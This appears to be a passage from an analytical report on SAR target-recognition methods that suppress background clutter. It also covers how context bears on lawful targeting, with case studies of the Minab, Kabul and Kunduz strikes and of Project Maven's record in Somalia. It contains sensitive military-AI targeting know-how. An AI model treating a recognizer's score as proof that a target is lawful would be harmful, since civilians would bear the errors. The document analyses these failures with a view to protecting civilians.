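Masking blanks out everything around the vehicle, both in training and in use. Clutter swapping leaves the input image whole but trains the recognizer on vehicles pasted onto many different patches of ground, so that the ground no longer predicts the vehicle type. Contrastive alignment also uses altered copies of the training images, and penalizes the network when its internal response to a vehicle changes with the ground.

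*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* compares its method with masking on MSTAR's ten vehicle types, and Geng and colleagues tested swapping on five. The table gives the results for one network, ResNet-18, on test images in which researchers replaced the ground with other real ground.

| Training | Types | Original ground | New ground | Outline needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
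| Ordinary | 10 | 98.4% | 41.7% | No |
| Masking, supplied outlines | 10 | 97.3% | 97.3% | Yes |
| Masking, automatic outlines | 10 | 95.2% | 54.3% | Yes |
| Contrastive alignment | 10 | 97.1% | 96.0% | No |
| Ordinary | 5 | 99.8% | 55.2% | No |
| Clutter swapping | 5 | – | 97.5% | No |

New ground doesn't affect masking with supplied outlines, because the mask deletes the background. But those outlines came from models of the vehicles, so a user would have to know a vehicle's type before the software could identify it. With automatic outlines, most of the advantage disappeared. Jang, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion*, trained a network to separate vehicles from clutter without any outlines. Two parts of the network, one for the target and one for the clutter, compete to account for each patch of the image. The network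 did better than earlier methods of this kind, but on ATRNet-STAR's main test its regions had an average overlap score of only 37% with the real ones, where 100% is a perfect match.

A mask drawn tightly around the vehicle also deletes its radar shadow. In a 2018 study that Shaya summarizes, a network identified 77.0% of MSTAR vehicles from their shadows alone. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* therefore keeps the shadow's outline along with the vehicle's pixels. The shadow's shape changes with the radar's angle, however, so it isn't fully dependable either.

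Geng and colleagues kept the shadows when they swapped clutter, and used separate sets of backgrounds for training and testing, so the network couldn't have memorized the test backgrounds. Adding a second altered copy of each training image raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 98.4%. A smaller network's accuracy fell to 38.6% on new backgrounds after ordinary training, but recovered to 91.5% with one altered copy of each image and 96.0% with two. Some of the recovery may come from the pasting, which left the same kind of artificial edge around the vehicle in the training and test images.

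Contrastive alignment starts with a network that already performs well. For each training image, the program makes a copy with the same vehicle and shadow on blank ground or random noise. It then trains the network to classify both versions correctly and to produce similar internal values for them, with the largest penalties on the values that change most. Before this training, replacing the ground lowered accuracy by 48 to 73 points across six networks. Afterward, it lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and the training itself reduced accuracy on the original images by at most 1.3 points. Brighter ground still caused errors, and ResNet-18 lost 17.5 points when the researchers doubled the strength of the clutter relative to the vehicle.

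A retrained network might not be 96% accurate in a new city, because real buildings and trees also alter the vehicle's own pixels, which replacing the ground doesn't do. In real new scenes, Shaya's network gained eight points from target-only input, far less than the results on the swapped images suggest. Shaya proposes using a real change of scene to compare several ways of reducing the background's influence, but hasn't yet done so.

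All three methods also discard useful surroundings along with accidental ones. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) states the underlying assumption in its formal model, in which the object alone determines the class and the background determines some other attribute. That assumption suits a network that must tell a T-62 from a T-72, but in a search for launchers, the same training would teach the network to ignore revetments and roads as well as the texture of the grass.

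A designer can avoid this by removing the background only from the input to the network that names the vehicle, and running a separate revetment detector whose likelihood ratio analysts can update. This also makes it safer to multiply the two pieces of evidence, because the vehicle score no longer includes the revetment. But the score then depends on the vehicle alone, and the researchers who developed contrastive alignment warn that networks focused so closely on the target may be more vulnerable to interference with it.

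## Context in decisions to attack, and how it leads to mistakes

Correctly identifying a truck as a missile launcher doesn't establish that a commander may attack it. The law of armed conflict permits attacks only on military objectives, and an object becomes one through what it contributes to the fighting. A good recognizer would give the same label to a launcher deployed with a missile battery and to the same model on display outside a museum, but only the deployed launcher is a military objective. For ordinary trucks and buildings, knowing the type of object is even less help in deciding whether it is a military objective.

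### What the law requires

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective by two tests. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use." Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time." Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a 2026 strike on an Iranian school, interprets those last words as a requirement to assess the object as it is at that time.

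Only "nature" comes close to what a recognizer means by type. The other grounds make some context part of the legal definition itself.

| Ground | Example | What an image can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A missile launcher | Often enough to establish the type |
| Location | A mountain pass that an army must cross | The terrain, but not the army's plans |
| Purpose | A bus depot that an army intends to use for tank repairs | Very little until the work begins |
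| Use | A school where troops have set up a command post | Military vehicles or antennas on the day of the image |

If there is doubt about whether an object normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, Article 52 of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. The Protocol has a similar rule for people. Neither rule gives a percentage at which doubt ends, so a designer can't turn the presumption into a threshold on a recognizer's score.

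Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't civilian, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so an officer checking a fixed building weeks before a war can do much more than a pilot under fire.

The United States isn't a party to the Protocol, but as Just Security explains, the definition of a military objective and the duty to verify are widely regarded as customary law, which binds even countries that haven't joined the treaty. American practice still differs in places. The Defense Department counts some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities that pay for it, as military objectives, though many other lawyers disagree. Until July 2023, its *Law of War Manual* also denied that customary law contained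 a presumption of civilian status. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

There is also disagreement about honest mistakes. Just Security says the basic rule requires that the target actually be a military objective, whatever the attacker believed, but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is one. Under the US position, much depends on whether that belief was reasonable, and therefore on how the attacker used context.

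### Treating nearness as proof

A building next to a naval base is more likely to be military, which can justify a closer look but doesn't make the building a military objective. "Location" in Article 52 refers to a place whose own position matters to the fighting, and the position of a house beside a barracks seldom does. If an attack on the barracks would also damage the house, the commander has to count that damage as civilian harm.

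On February 28, 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine's office (2026) wrote that the missiles had killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). It had once been part of the base. It was also one of more than 30 schools serving families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Software that mapped such connections might well have linked the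 school to the base. But being a naval officer's child, or teaching one, is not a contribution to military action.

Hegseth alleged after the strike that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Military use can make a school a military objective, but an attacker would need evidence about this school at that time, not about Iranian schools in general. Experts told the Washington Post that being beside the Guard's compound, or even inside it, didn't make the school a legitimate target (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

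The school was on a list of naval targets reportedly because of an old label. Nearness is probably more of a reason it looked plausible there than a reason it was listed.

### Using context that is out of date

The preliminary American investigation found that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used outdated data to create the strike coordinates, as The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had labeled the school building a military target. The label was correct when the building belonged to the base.

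| Date | What had changed, or what someone had recorded |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building and the base in one compound |
| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrances |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in an intelligence tool |
| 2022 | New walls also separate a medical clinic from nearby buildings |
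| February 2026 | The DIA's label for the school is still "military" |

The analyst's 2019 note didn't reach the officers choosing targets because the tool had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays this finding from the Los Angeles Times and adds that reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

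The Decoder also relays a report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence and play area had appeared, and someone who compared it with the label should still have noticed the change.

Alerts in the target-development software also warned officers that some intelligence was years out of date, according to CNN's sources, whose account The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security finds this use hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, because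 the target was fixed and public satellite images showed its conversion.

No image recognizer is known to have mislabeled the school. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the wider campaign. But officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people had probably put the compound on a target list long before the war. Just Security raises the possibility that software passed the old label along and made it look better supported than it was, though that would still be a database error rather than a mistake in recognizing an image.

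These accounts rely largely on anonymous officials. An independent officer submitted findings in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that in July members of Congress were calling for their release. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after November 3 at the earliest.

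Old labels become a serious problem even if buildings rarely change use. Suppose that 2% of the buildings on a target list become civilian each year and nobody updates the list. After one year, 20 labels in 1,000 are wrong, and after ten years about 180 are. A person looking at a single entry can't tell whether the label is one year old or ten unless the entry is dated.

### Reading an innocent act as a military one

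On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization.

General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, explained the reasoning that September. Intelligence reports had warned that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Corolla in an attack, and analysts had seen one stop at a place they associated with the group. They followed it for about eight hours as the driver made more stops and men loaded objects into it, and they inferred that it was carrying explosives. The New York Times found security camera footage of Ahmadi and his colleagues filling containers with water for him to take home.

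The analysts did see a white Corolla, several stops and men loading containers. A recognizer would have been right to label the car a Corolla and the objects containers. But white Corollas were very common in Kabul, and people who aren't bombers also carry containers and visit several places in a day.

Watching for longer doesn't help if the observer gives each ordinary act a little too much weight. Suppose an analyst judges each of ten stops to be twice as likely for a bomber as for an aid worker. Multiplying the ratios raises the odds of a bomber by a factor of 1,024. If aid workers actually make such stops just as often as bombers do, the ten stops should leave the odds unchanged. Once the analyst suspects a bomb, that suspicion also affects how later acts look, so the judgments are no longer independent.

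Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reached a similar conclusion in November 2021. He attributed the strike to mistakes in carrying it out, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. He also reported that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though a viewer would have had to be looking for one to notice. His recommendations included a procedure for challenging the team's conclusion before a strike. His published findings concern people watching drone video, and no image recognizer is known to have been used.

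### Discarding signs that an object is civilian

Early on October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead. The intended target was a government intelligence headquarters that Afghan forces believed the Taliban had occupied.

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, presented the investigation's findings that November. The crew had taken off without a normal briefing or the no-strike list, which included the hospital. On the way, the aircraft's electronics failed, cutting off video and electronic messages. The crew then moved farther away because they believed someone had fired a missile at the aircraft, and from that distance the headquarters' coordinates directed their sensors to an open field. They looked nearby for a building that matched a description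 from the ground and settled on the hospital.

The hospital matched the description only loosely, as a large building near a field, and the crew had evidence against the match. When the aircraft returned to its original position, the coordinates correctly pointed to the headquarters, but the crew kept relying on the description. They also saw no hostile activity at the hospital. A minute before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to their own headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

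MSF telephoned an American officer 12 minutes after the firing began. By the time the headquarters understood the mistake, the gunship had stopped firing. Central Command concluded in April 2016 that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but that the strike wasn't a war crime because they hadn't known they were hitting a hospital.

As in Kabul, the official account describes human errors and equipment failures, and no image recognizer is known to have been involved. But a recognizer trained to ignore the background would discard the same sort of evidence, such as a playground or a hospital's markings. To keep that evidence, designers need a separate process that looks for signs of civilian use and checks coordinates against no-strike lists.

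An enemy can make a weapons depot look like a school by painting a play area beside it. The disguise doesn't give the depot legal protection, but the play area is still a reason to check, since an attacker who wrongly assumes it is fake may kill children.

### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

American forces reportedly used a recognizer in an attack near Barisha, Syria, in October 2019. Shabibi (2026) describes the attack in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. The account draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The Pentagon's Project Maven trained software to find people and vehicles in drone video. During the raid on the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who later told NPR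 that they were on their way home from an olive press.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone still had to decide what the vehicle was doing about 300 meters from the raid. The American military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

Airwars has also tried to compare civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival in Somalia. Manson dates its introduction there to December 2017, so the analysis takes the two years on either side and counts strikes that local or official sources attribute to US forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the counts:

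| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, and most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a higher rate per strike. The rise in the share of strikes with casualties is uncertain because the early period had only about nine such strikes. If the true share hadn't changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

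The analysis can't establish which strikes Maven influenced, since the Pentagon rarely discloses that. Other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians (The Intercept, 2019). The looser rule applied for only about the last nine months of the "before" period. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of contractors.

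The counts are uncertain. Several countries' forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that trackers who use broad criteria for inclusion can attribute another country's strike to the United States. But official counts alone probably miss many deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from American actions since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five.

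Manson reports that Maven's first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects, and sometimes fewer than 10%, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models were trained on thousands of hours of drone video recorded there. Even a reliable accuracy figure couldn't connect the software to particular deaths without a record of which detections led to strikes.

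Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir joined the program only after Google left in 2018, so its statement is mostly about a later system. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair criticism of claims that it did, but the Somali data don't show that Maven increased harm either.

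### How context-aware systems could prevent mistakes

The strongest argument for such systems is that much of the missing evidence at Minab and Kunduz was already in somebody's records. At Kunduz, a program could have compared the gunship's coordinates with the no-strike list and warned headquarters before the crew fired. This would have required only a distance calculation, not image recognition.

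At Minab, software could have compared old and new satellite images and flagged the wall, the entrances and the play area. Albergotti reports that computer vision tools could already do this, but that human reviewers normally had to notice something odd before requesting a comparison. A search of public records would also have helped, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person.

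Context can work better here than in a search for launchers, because a false alarm leads to another look instead of an attack. Suppose 5 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian, and a check catches four of them but also flags 5% of the real military objectives. Analysts would have about 54 targets to review, which is manageable before a planned campaign, and the review could prevent four wrongful attacks. The fifth civilian target would remain on the list, so officers couldn't treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is military.

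An automated check wouldn't have solved every problem at Minab. One tool had recorded the changes and another had warned about old data, but the information had to reach the target list, and someone had to act on it. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told Albergotti that people might come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

Speed could also cancel the benefit. Albergotti argues that automation may be more careful than people in each case but still cause deadly errors at scale by allowing more strikes. In the Somali figures, with 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total at 25. A fair test of whether a system protects civilians would therefore measure both the harm per strike and the total harm, and would compare periods or places with the same rules for approving strikes.

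### What to show the person deciding

A single score, such as "92% military target," would hide most of what went wrong in these cases. It would combine the object's type, its surroundings and its legal status, and a high score could come almost entirely from an old map. A recognizer should instead show its evidence about the object separately from its evidence about the context, with a date for each item. For an invented building with a history like the school's, the display might look like this:

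| Evidence | What it supports | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Object:** long building with a courtyard | Barracks, offices or a school | Image from two days ago |
| **Context:** inside a naval base's perimeter | Military use | Image from 2013 |
| **Context:** "military" label in the database | Military use | Based on the 2013 image |
| **Context:** wall and separate street entrance | Civilian use | Images from 2016 to two days ago |
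| **Context:** play area | Civilian use | Images from 2017 to two days ago |
| **Present use** | Not established | No recent report |

The perimeter and the label shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence, since both come from the same image. The date must also show when someone observed the fact, not when someone last opened the file. Reviewers looked at the Minab entry several times without correcting it, so a "last reviewed" date would have made the label seem more current than it was.

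For a vehicle, the relevant observations may be only minutes old. A display for the Kabul strike could have listed a white Corolla as the object, the stops and loading as context, and "explosives" as an unconfirmed inference. It would also need a place for contrary evidence, such as a child entering the courtyard. If the recognizer uses a revetment as context, the display should give the date of the image and the date and region of the counts used to calculate the revetment's likelihood ratio.

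Designers can't produce this display from a network that gives one score for a whole chip. Even with separate scores, the "object" label on the screen is wrong if that score changes when only the background does.

The usefulness of even a well-designed display depends on what the officer has to do with it. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not ensure control over decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed warnings already in the software. A stricter system could withhold approval of a fixed target until a named officer had checked a recent image and recorded what the building was being used for.
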